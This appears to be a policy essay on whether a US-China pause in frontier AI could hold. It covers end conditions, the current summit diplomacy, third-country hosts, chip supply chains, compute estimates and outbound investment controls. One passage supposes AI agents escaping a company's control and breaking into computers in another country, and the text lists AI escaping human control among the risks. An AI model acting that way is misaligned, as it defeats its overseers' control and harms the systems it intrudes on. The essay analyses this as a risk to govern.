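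A fixed end date is the easiest condition for ending the pause to verify, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer. Companies that expected the pause to lapse could spend its last months preparing to expand. Governments could instead wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted the pause to continue could stage an incident, and a quiet period with today's models would reveal little about stronger ones.

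A panel of experts might judge the danger better than any formula. Scher and colleagues, for instance, would wait for an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work. But a government that worries mainly about unemployment may disagree with a panel that worries about extinction, and neither the United States nor China would readily let a panel make the decision.

Technical tests can also mislead, though they look more objective. In one that Finke describes, well-rewarded testers spent 3,000 hours in total trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a pact had made passing this test the condition for ending the pause, the pause could have ended less than a week before the protection failed.

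Finke therefore recommends putting off the choice. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would have to accept them. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke expects them to relax it in steps, by raising a limit on training compute.

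This answers Ball's question for a large group of countries, such as the NATO members and China that Finke has in mind, but it works less well for two. Both governments would have to agree to an extension, so either could end the pause after five years by refusing. If the pause instead continued until both agreed to lift it, each could block the other from resuming work, and a government that wanted to resume would be more likely to leave or cheat. Finke also suggests letting part of the membership approve the next phase, but in a two-country pact one government would then decide for both.

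Five years is also much longer than Gan's example can support. To last that long, a bilateral pact would need cheaper inspections or a limit on chips. Otherwise, it would need an earlier restart date. Gan suggests a detection standard that becomes stricter as the response time shrinks. A limit on training compute alone would not produce the frozen frontier that Gan assumes. Finke points out that better algorithms and data would keep improving AI under such a limit, so one country could gain on the other without breaking any rule.

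Under Finke's plan, either government could also leave early by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice. Finke intends this for cases where a country outside the agreement has just acquired enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the members would have time to respond before that country was ready. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if there were no capable outsiders. A pact between only two countries would have the most outsiders, so it would need the clause most.

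The United States has already left one bilateral treaty because of threats from third parties. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted American and Soviet missile defences, had no end date but allowed withdrawal after extraordinary events. The United States withdrew in 2002, and President George W. Bush argued that the treaty hindered protection against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks". Russia later accused the United States of breaking New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic nuclear weapons, and suspended its participation in the treaty, which has since expired. These cases suggest that a bilateral pause would be vulnerable to events in third countries and to accusations that no outside body could settle.

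### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have not negotiated a pause. They met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Washington they established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which differ mainly in vocabulary. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

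Trump rejected a slowdown at the end of the same summit. He told reporters that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead over China at a year or a year and a half, well above the seven months that Epoch AI measures on average. He was also reluctant to share information, and said that a country in the lead does not "open it up". Gan's model includes the money and effort that inspections require but not the secrets that a country might give away by admitting inspectors, and this is probably the model's most optimistic part. An American president who thinks he is far ahead may worry more about losing secrets than about the money and effort.

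Beijing dismissed Amodei's plan as a Cold War script, and it has not welcomed American proposals for pacing either. But Chinese officials do support talks on safety. In Shenzhen, Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

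The incident channel is the most concrete project so far, but its terms were still unclear shortly before that meeting. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end. A stolen model, a cyberattack by AI agents and a market crash could all qualify. The article also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, who calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thinks Trump can approve talks more easily because he is confident in the American lead. In Gan's model, the same confidence makes a pact harder to keep, because a follower that expects less from a race also gets less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat.

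A working channel could still help a later pause. Gan assumes that every report of cheating is true. In practice, AI agents that escaped from a company's control in one country might break into computers in the other, whose government could mistake this for an attack or for evidence of a secret programme. The channel would let the first country's government explain what had happened, although the second might not believe it.

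Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Beijing opposed the rule and threatened countermeasures. Such a restriction could make a bilateral pause slightly easier to keep by slowing the trailing country. Gan estimates that halving the growth of that country's research capacity would lengthen the time it needs to catch up from 12 months to 13.3. But the rule also gives Beijing another reason to see American talk of safety as a way of holding China back.

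The meeting produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, although the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI. The clearest result was an understanding about military AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the next day that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that no major operation should start without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither side had explained how it would work when Udinmwen (2026) described it on 28 November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It would restrict how armed forces use AI, but not what companies build. Bessent said that it did not affect competition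 between the two countries and that American laboratories had to keep their lead (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

Trump went further on 20 November, announcing that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails, the two of us", because super intelligence might turn out to be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would require or when the two countries would negotiate them. In Shenzhen that same week, Trump had declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two statements are compatible if he objects to worldwide rules more than to a deal with Xi. In that case, a bilateral arrangement would have better prospects in Washington than a global treaty. However, nothing he has announced would stop or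 slow any company's work. The two presidents are expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, a few weeks before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

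## Which other countries would have to join

If the United States and China both stopped, the most advanced remaining developers would be in countries such as France and South Korea. Scher and colleagues expect that, without global enforcement, a pause limited to the two powers would be undone by the next closest developer, "likely in a couple of years". This is a rough judgement, as is their estimate of six months for an American pause.

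Developers in third countries could start from a Chinese open-weight model instead of their own. If that left them 8 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, they would have to gain 4 points a year to catch up in two years. That is a little under 40 per cent of the recent Chinese rate of 10.5 points a year. A third country could only keep gaining 4 points a year if it had enough chips, power, money and skilled staff.

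### What a host needs

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) likewise finds that, under ordinary competition, only a handful of countries have the computing power, data, talent and capital to build competitive frontier models. Most others adapt open-weight models to local data, which costs far less.

Computing power is the easiest of these to put a number on. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose that a pause froze the frontier at ten times that level, 10²⁷. The Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a common unit, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a large training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. For a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

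chips needed = 10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 290,000

At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, the site would need about 400 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces.

Such a site would hold only a small part of the world's AI chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Applying the remaining 18 per cent to Stanford's total would give third countries about 3 million H100-equivalents, ten times what the run requires.

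American companies control much of this, however. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and they run data centres on several continents. An American pause could forbid them to use those machines for frontier training or rent them out for it. The chips that matter most are therefore those outside both countries that belong to neither country's companies, and there are probably far fewer than 3 million of them.

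Building a new site depends on how soon it can get electricity. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled the returns on data centres in different countries and found that speed matters more than energy prices or tax breaks. A year's delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, so a company should be willing to pay at least double the American price for power to open a year sooner. European industrial electricity costs roughly double the American price, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. The higher price alone would not necessarily keep a displaced laboratory out of Europe, but a long wait for a grid connection might.

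Companies plan to build most of their new capacity in a few places. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) counts 48.5 gigawatts of AI data centres in their published plans for 2030. Three countries would have 81 per cent of this capacity, and the ten largest national markets would have 93 per cent. Even the remaining 7 per cent would be about 3.4 gigawatts, enough for eight of the runs above at once if it were all in one place.

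### The candidates

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies the United States and China as the only jurisdictions with frontier developers, based on California's definition and estimates of training compute up to 30 July 2026.

South Korea looks like the strongest overall candidate. Its developers released nine notable language models in 2025, compared with six from Europe and two from Britain, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that draws on Epoch's data. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make the memory that AI chips need. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced South Korean sites of 3 gigawatts and 1 gigawatt, though companies often announce more than they build.

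France has Mistral, which former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded in Paris in 2023. The country's nuclear power stations are an advantage, but it imports its AI chips. Estimates of French computing capacity vary widely depending on what they include. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* gives France 2.4 million H100-equivalents. But it also gives the United Arab Emirates 23.1 million, more than Stanford counts in the whole world, so the list must include sites that nobody has built yet.

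Some of the world's most experienced AI researchers live in Britain, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the country has little computing power for AI. An American pause that bound Google would leave these researchers looking for other work. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the UK, Germany and Japan, all traditional powers in supercomputing, now play only marginal roles in AI computing. Japan is more important as a supplier than as a host for AI development, because it has a large industry in chipmaking equipment and materials.

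The Gulf states are in the opposite position to Britain. The Emirates have announced a 5-gigawatt site and Saudi Arabia three sites totalling 3.5 gigawatts. Both have money to spend, and the Carnegie Endowment ranks the Emirates alongside the United States at the top of its list for data centres. But they would have to bring in most of their frontier researchers from abroad, and they depend on Washington for chips. They are also exposed to war. When fighting with Iran threatened shipping through the Strait of Hormuz in April 2026, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

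India has a great many engineers and 5 gigawatts of announced data centre sites, but The Indian Express' *'Strategic and essential'* notes that it still lacks global-scale AI infrastructure. Israel has skilled chip designers and AI researchers but little room for giant data centres. Taiwan makes the chips but imports nearly all its fuel, so it would struggle to power many of them at home.

A country can host chips for foreign AI developers even if, like Malaysia, it has no developer of its own near the frontier. Chinese companies already rent American chips there. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that data centres abroad will supply about 24 per cent of China's computing power by the end of 2026, three-quarters of it from South-East Asia (iG, *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips*, 2026). The institute warns that this is hard to measure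 because cloud companies rarely reveal their customers. An American laboratory could also rent chips abroad to evade a pause.

### How a few suppliers could bind the rest

All these countries would need chips that none of them can make alone. American companies design most of them. Nvidia's chips provide more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* also tracks the other large American designers, Google, Amazon and AMD, and the Chinese designer Huawei. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip. It prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands sells. TSMC then joins the processors to stacks of fast memory, which come mainly from the two South Korean companies and from Micron in the United States.

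The governments of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could therefore stop nearly all new supply to a country that refused to join a pause. The US government can do much of this without the consent of the other three. Its foreign direct product rules claim authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology, and TSMC's factories use a lot of American equipment. Allied governments could still resist, and ASML and TSMC would lose sales, so the controls would last longer if those governments agreed to them.

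A holdout could not replace these suppliers quickly. New chip factories take years to build, according to CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. He thinks governments could track new chips far more easily than those already sold, because few factories make them. CNAS adds that the current chip shortage strengthens the American position. A pause would ease that shortage, but it would not add a manufacturer comparable to TSMC.

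China is the only serious alternative supplier. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Nvidia's chips already provide more than 10 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and even 4 per cent of that is 400,000, more than the run described above would need. In a bilateral pause, Beijing would therefore have to keep Huawei's chips from third countries as strictly as Washington kept Nvidia's.

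### Where control of chips stops working

Controls on sales have much less effect on chips a country already has. Barnett thinks diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force might deal with a few uncooperative states, but only if they don't hold too much hardware. He also expects some governments to stockpile chips if they see a ban coming. According to Stanford, the world's AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a coalition that took two years to negotiate could face about eleven times as much computing power by the end.

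Smuggling weakens the controls further. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. The United States had restricted these sales for three years and was watching China more closely than any other buyer. Even 290,000 would be enough for the 100-day run if one developer could gather the chips in one place.

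Progress in software causes the most trouble in the long run. The estimates that Barnett collects put the yearly fall in the operations needed for a given level of ability at anywhere from threefold to sixtyfold. Applied to the 290,000 chips above, they give very different results:

| Time since the pause began | H100s needed if requirements fall threefold a year | H100s needed if they fall sixtyfold a year |
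|---|---|---|
| Start | 290,000 | 290,000 |
| One year | 97,000 | 4,800 |
| Two years | 32,000 | 80 |

The right-hand column is probably too pessimistic for a pause. Researchers measured these rates while the world's richest laboratories were competing at full speed, and progress would slow once they stopped. Even the left-hand column is troubling, because many countries could gather 32,000 chips. Ordinary export controls work partly because the frontier keeps moving, so a country with old chips falls further behind. In a pause, the frontier would stay where it is, and old chips would become more useful relative to it every year.

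Scher and colleagues respond to this with much tighter rules. Their draft would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, require any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents to sit in a monitored facility, and restrict research into better algorithms. Sixteen chips cost about half a million dollars in 2025, so inspectors would have to look for clusters that a small company could afford. They can do that only with the local government's help. As training requires less computing power, a few suppliers can do less from outside, and more countries have to join.

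### The smallest coalition that could hold

A coalition of more than two states could still be much smaller than the United Nations. It would need the suppliers (the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan) and the likeliest hosts, such as France, Britain, the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, Israel and Malaysia. This list of about a dozen governments fits Ball's suggestion that the countries able to host large data centres might be enough, but it is not a forecast of who would agree.

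PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, helped write a plan of this kind, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). It would combine export controls and production quotas with a worldwide registry of chips, identity checks on chip buyers and limits built into the hardware. The paper compares its technical, tracking and legal measures to the legs of a tripod, which falls if any one is missing. The regime is meant to be global, but most of the measures begin with the companies that make and sell chips.

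Economists have studied whether countries would join environmental treaties. Scott Barrett showed in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that a treaty nobody can enforce tends to attract many members only when they gain little by cooperating. If the gains are large, a country does even better by staying out and benefiting from the others' restraint. William Nordhaus reached a similar result for the climate in *Climate Clubs* (2015), but in his model even a small tariff on imports from non-members could support a large and stable coalition with deep cuts in emissions.

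The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used a stronger penalty. Members had to stop importing those chemicals from non-members and, later, exporting to them. They also restricted trade in products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, non-members had fewer countries to trade these goods with. The treaty came into force only after at least eleven countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals had ratified it, so the first members did not have to bear the cost alone. A fund added in 1990 helped poorer countries pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

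An AI coalition could copy several of these features. Members would sell advanced chips only to one another, and only for permitted uses. They could also refuse to buy services from any model trained above the limit in a non-member country, the equivalent of the rule on refrigerators. A laboratory in a holdout country would lose its supply of chips and most of its customers. Scher and colleagues also suggest offering countries that join access to AI infrastructure, and imposing economic sanctions where that is not enough.

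Copying the rule on when the treaty takes effect would be harder. The United States and China together have about 82 per cent of AI computing power, so they could meet a two-thirds requirement by themselves, without the Netherlands or Taiwan. Negotiators could instead list essential suppliers that must join before the treaty takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 listed countries, and it has never entered into force because several of them have not ratified it.

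Taiwan would be especially hard to include because Beijing claims the island and opposes its membership of treaties between states. Taiwan could not sign the Montreal Protocol, but it followed the timetable anyway, and the protocol allowed members to trade with non-members that met its requirements. TSMC could comply with a pause on similar terms. Taiwan's government might hesitate to help run a system led partly by Beijing, especially if it believes that the world's need for its chips protects it from attack.

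The comparison with the ozone layer is imperfect because a single holdout could defeat a pause, whereas a few countries that kept using ozone-depleting chemicals would have done only limited damage, as with carbon emissions. Refrigerator makers also had substitutes for those chemicals, but a government that believes superintelligence would bring it military superiority has no substitute, and might accept losing all its trade to get superintelligence. Trade penalties should work well on Malaysia or France, which want chips mainly for business, but are less certain to work on a state that feels threatened by its neighbours.

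### Pax Silica and the November chip rule

The United States already leads a coalition built around the chip supply chain, Pax Silica, though its goal is to speed up AI development rather than pause it. The coalition launched in December 2025 with partners that included Japan, South Korea and Israel. Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands signed up in June 2026, bringing the number of supporters above twenty, according to *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026).

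On 15 November 2026 ten of the participants signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to protect technologies that would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, and to cooperate in enforcing their own rules. The declaration sets up working groups, including one on supply chains and one on security, but imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

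Several countries important to a pause have not signed. They include Taiwan, which makes the chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the lithography machines. France and Saudi Arabia are also missing. China was never likely to sign, and its foreign ministry responded that countries should not form "exclusive groupings" over AI, as Tseng reported for The Epoch Times.

The American chip rule released the next day has much more legal force. Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if the centre will give companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set limit of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is less than a three-hundredth of what the 10²⁷ run would need, so the rule could catch preparations for frontier training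 long before they were complete.

The rule also covers some chips that buyers already have. A foreign data centre must get American permission before it starts offering the restricted access on machines it installed earlier (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, a penalty similar to the one in Nordhaus's model. It is unclear how well the department can enforce the rule on a data centre that hides its customers. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule.

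About 40 countries already needed licences for advanced chips. The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies. It also tightens the requirements for the Emirates, where only certain approved companies are exempt, and limits whose designs a chip factory may make without a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Taiwanese designers can qualify as authorised, but Israeli designers cannot and will face immediate disruption unless they already have a separate approval.

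Singapore, Israel and the Emirates had all signed the San Francisco Declaration a day before Washington released these restrictions. Pax Silica is therefore a weak club in Nordhaus's sense, because membership does not guarantee a country better access to chips than it would have outside. A coalition for a pause would have to offer its members more reliable benefits.

Washington would also have to change what triggers the controls. The November rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters, so Mistral could train a frontier model in France on any number of American chips without breaching it. An earlier American regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, came closer to what a pause needs. It sorted countries into three groups and capped the total computing power of countries in the middle group, including India, Israel and the Emirates (Hughes Hubbard & Reed, *Navigating New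 US AI Controls*, 2025). The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and the November rule formally repealed it.

China's role would be the hardest part of such a system to negotiate. American chip controls are now largely meant to keep China behind, and Beijing would be unlikely to help enforce them on third countries while they still applied to Chinese companies. Lifting them in exchange for China's help would leave China with many more chips if the pause broke down. By the reasoning in Gan's model, that would give the United States less time to detect cheating. A compromise might let China buy chips only for monitored data centres, where inspectors could check that nobody was using the chips for training.

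## Controls on investment abroad

A laboratory in a third country needs money as well as chips, and much of the world's venture capital is American. Ball's second question was whether a bilateral pause would need capital controls. Such controls can restrict all money leaving a country, ban investment in one industry, or only require investors to report certain deals. China restricts outward investment of every kind. The United States bans some investments in Chinese AI companies, requires reports on others, and lets its investors fund AI almost anywhere else.

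### General capital controls

Under a general control, residents need the state's permission to send money abroad, whatever the purpose. Banks do most of the enforcement by refusing transfers that lack the right papers. In China, a company investing abroad must get approval from, or file with, the state planning agency and the commerce ministry, while another agency oversees the foreign exchange (Mondaq, *China's New ODI Regulations*, 2026). A regulation in force since July 2026 explicitly covers individual residents too and adds a national security review. Violators face fines, forced sales and limits on later investment abroad, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

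Large sums still leave China, with outbound direct investment reaching $128.62 billion in the first three quarters of 2026 (Xinhua, *China issues revised administrative measures for outbound investment*, 2026). The system mainly gives the government a say in where the money goes. In the spring of 2025, for instance, Beijing told officials to hold off on approving investments in the United States, which could have helped it in trade talks (Bloomberg Government, *China Restricts Companies From Investing in US as Tensions Rise*, 2025).

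People usually get around general controls through trade or money already abroad. An importer can pay an inflated bill to a foreign partner, who keeps the difference for him. A multinational can leave its foreign profits in a subsidiary and invest them from there.

Democracies used such controls for decades after 1945. The Bretton Woods agreement of 1944 committed governments to fixed exchange rates, but they also wanted to set their own interest rates. If money could move freely, investors would take it out of any country with lower interest rates than its neighbours, and that country's government would have to raise rates or devalue its currency. The negotiators also remembered how sudden outflows of money had damaged economies between the wars. The founding articles of the International Monetary Fund therefore explicitly allowed members to control movements of capital. Britain kept its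 controls until 1979 and France until about 1990.

The controls also restricted ordinary travellers. In the late 1960s British holidaymakers could take only £50 in foreign currency abroad. In 1983 the French government limited each adult to 2,000 francs a year for travel abroad and banned the use of bank cards there. Both countries devalued despite their controls, Britain in 1967 and France three times between 1981 and 1983.

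The United States adopted narrower controls, aimed largely at its allies. From 1963 it taxed Americans who bought securities from most rich countries. In 1968 President Lyndon Johnson barred American companies from sending new investment capital to most of continental Western Europe. Both measures ended in 1974. Many companies had borrowed dollars in Europe and kept investing there, which helped to build a large dollar market in London, outside American regulation.

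All these governments were trying to limit the total amount of money leaving the country, so they could tolerate some evasion. A pause would need to stop much smaller sums. Sixteen H100 chips cost about half a million dollars in 2025, so the 290,000 needed for a 10²⁷ training run would cost about $9 billion. Americans own more than $30 trillion of foreign assets, over three thousand times as much. A control on all of that money would burden millions of investors who have nothing to do with AI, and could still miss the few billion dollars that would fund a training run. The answer to Ball's question therefore depends on the narrower measures.

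### The American rule on investment in Chinese AI

An outbound investment rule bans only certain investments abroad. President Joe Biden ordered the US rule in August 2023, and it took effect on 2 January 2025. It applies to investments in Chinese companies, including those in Hong Kong and Macau, that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. The US Treasury proposed a much stricter version in October 2026. The older rule still applies, and the law calls for a final version of the new rule by 13 March 2027.

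The rule in force bans some AI investments and requires investors to report others, depending on the system's training compute and purpose. Pillsbury gives the ban's main threshold as 10²⁵ operations, the same figure PauseAI proposed for its pause. The threshold is 10²⁴ for systems trained mainly on biological sequence data. The ban also covers systems meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, regardless of compute. Outside the ban, investors must report deals with companies whose systems exceed 10²³ operations or serve certain other sensitive purposes.

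Under the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024), investors do not need permission before a deal but must check for themselves whether it breaks the rule. The Treasury may later ask what they knew or could have found out "through a reasonable and diligent inquiry". The rule binds American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. It also forbids an American who manages a foreign fund from knowingly directing a deal that would be illegal for an American investor.

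Violations carry the same penalties as breaches of American sanctions, which can include prison. The October proposal mentions only civil penalties, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The maximum fine would be the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the deal, and the Treasury could force the investor to sell. The threat of a fine and a forced sale should deter a pension fund, but might not deter a venture investor who hopes to make ten times his money and thinks the Treasury is unlikely to notice.

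The Treasury has too few staff to watch every AI investment in Europe, Asia and the Gulf. Congress authorised up to $150 million for the programme, but the Treasury requested less than $10 million and seven new civilian staff, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026).

### How investors can get around it

The rule requires an American company to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent any foreign company it controls from making a banned investment. Control usually means holding more than half of the votes, and the Treasury counts indirect holdings. Suppose an American firm owns 60 per cent of a company in Luxembourg, which owns 40 per cent of one in Ireland, and the American firm also holds 15 per cent of the Irish company directly. Because the American firm controls the Luxembourg company, the Treasury credits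 it with the whole 40 per cent. Its total is 55 per cent, so it controls the Irish company too. If it owned only 50 per cent of the Luxembourg company, the Treasury would credit it with half of the 40 per cent. Its total would then be 35 per cent, and it would not have to prevent the Irish company from making a banned investment.

Foreign funds leave a wider gap. An American breaks the rules if he puts money into a foreign fund knowing that it will probably invest in Chinese AI, and the fund then makes an investment that would be illegal for him. He can avoid the violation by getting a binding promise that the fund will not use his money for that purpose. But the fund can still put its foreign clients' money into a Chinese laboratory and use his for other investments, so the laboratory may receive just as much as before.

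Publicly traded shares are exempt, so Americans can buy stock in a listed Chinese AI company as long as they get no special say in running it. The proposal would also let American banks hold shares briefly while managing a company's first sale of stock. National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) therefore predicts that the new bans will fall most heavily on private and venture investments. Ordinary loans are also exempt unless they give the lender a share of the profits or a say in management. This exemption would matter a good deal in a pause, since companies often borrow to build data centres.

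Investors who are neither American nor in the United States can ignore the rule, and they include some of the richest backers of AI. SoftBank of Japan has put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI, and MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has bought shares in OpenAI and xAI. If work at those companies stopped, investors like these would have good reason to fund a laboratory closer to home instead.

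### A duty to report

A duty to report an investment does not prevent it. Under the American rule, investors generally have 30 days after a reportable deal closes to notify the Treasury, and by then the laboratory already has the money. The Treasury received only about 100 reports in the first 21 months.

The Treasury's first fine was $200,000, according to KSAT's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026). It went to the parent company of Plug and Play, a Californian start-up investor, for not reporting that a fund it controlled in China had put $92,500 into a Shanghai robotics company. The Treasury discovered the deal through its own monitoring, so it can sometimes find even small investments that nobody reports.

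Investors can avoid a reporting duty in the same ways as they can avoid the ban, and anyone planning to break the law is unlikely to report it. But officials would still learn from honest investors' reports which laboratories were growing abroad and who else was funding them. They could pass those laboratories' names to the enforcers of chip controls, who could check whether the laboratories were buying or renting large numbers of chips. A reporting duty is probably the cheapest way to get the financial intelligence that PauseAI wants.

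### Turning the rule on allies

The American programme is meant to keep money from rivals. To support a bilateral pause, it would have to stop Americans from investing in countries such as France, South Korea and Israel. Investments in China would matter less because Chinese laboratories would have stopped too.

| | Rule in force | October 2026 proposal | Needed for a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | China, including Hong Kong and Macau | Also Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Maduro | Every country outside the pause that could host frontier AI |
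| AI companies | Ban above 10²⁵ operations or for certain uses; reports on some others | Ban if the company develops any AI system | Ban if the company works above the pause's limit |
| Publicly traded shares | Exempt | Exempt | Ban on buying newly issued shares |
| Ordinary loans | Allowed | Allowed | Ban for large data centres and chip factories |

Changing the list of countries would probably take an act of Congress, because the COINS Act names them (Kelley Drye, *Treasury Proposes Expanded Rule On U.S. Outbound Investment*, 2026), though the Treasury may add technologies. A president might instead use emergency powers, as Biden did in 2023, but would have to declare that AI work in friendly countries was an emergency for the United States. There is a precedent for treating allies this way, since President Johnson restricted investment in Western Europe to protect the dollar. Such restrictions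 would be harder to defend today, when the San Francisco Declaration commits several of these allies to protecting sensitive technology alongside the United States.

If Congress began to write an investment rule only when a pause started, the rule could arrive after the pause had failed. Biden's order took almost 17 months to become a working rule, and the COINS Act gave the Treasury 450 days, about 15 months, to write the next one. Most of the estimates for an American pause had China catching up within six to twelve months. The rule would have to be ready beforehand, or take effect at once and leave the details for later.

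The rule would also need a different test of which companies it covers. Coverage currently depends on whether a company is Chinese, which can be hard to determine. After the start-up Manus moved from China to Singapore, the Treasury struggled to justify its review of an American fund's investment in it, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026). The proposal would add a test based on where a company does most of its business. For a pause, the rule would instead need to cover any company training above the limit in a third country, wherever it is registered.

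The most awkward change would be to the compute threshold, because the Treasury has just proposed dropping it. The proposal would ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system. The Treasury's reason, quoted in Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026), is that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". The proposal also counts a company as a developer if it builds an agent on someone else's model, according to Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026). If the United States extended that ban to Europe, Americans could not invest in much of Europe's software industry, almost none of which does frontier work.

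A pause already needs a legal limit on training, so the investment rule could use the same limit, but it would then have the same faults. An investor also puts money into a start-up long before its largest training run and can't know how large that run will be. The law could make the start-up promise to stay below the limit and make the investor sell its stake if the start-up broke that promise, but by then the start-up might have spent the money.

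Other countries would need similar rules to stop their own investors. The COINS Act encourages American officials to help allies build programmes like the American one, and the European Union has begun to consider its own. Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading partners to align their rules with its own. All these efforts are aimed at China, so a European rule copied from the American one would block German investment in China but not in France.

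### Beijing's controls on American money

China has reportedly also restricted American investment in its own technology companies. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese regulators had told several private technology companies, including the AI start-ups Moonshot AI and StepFun, to refuse American capital in funding rounds unless they had explicit approval (AsiaOne, *China to curb US investment in tech companies, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). Regulators also did not want ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to approve sales of existing shares to American investors without permission. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and the Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the matter.

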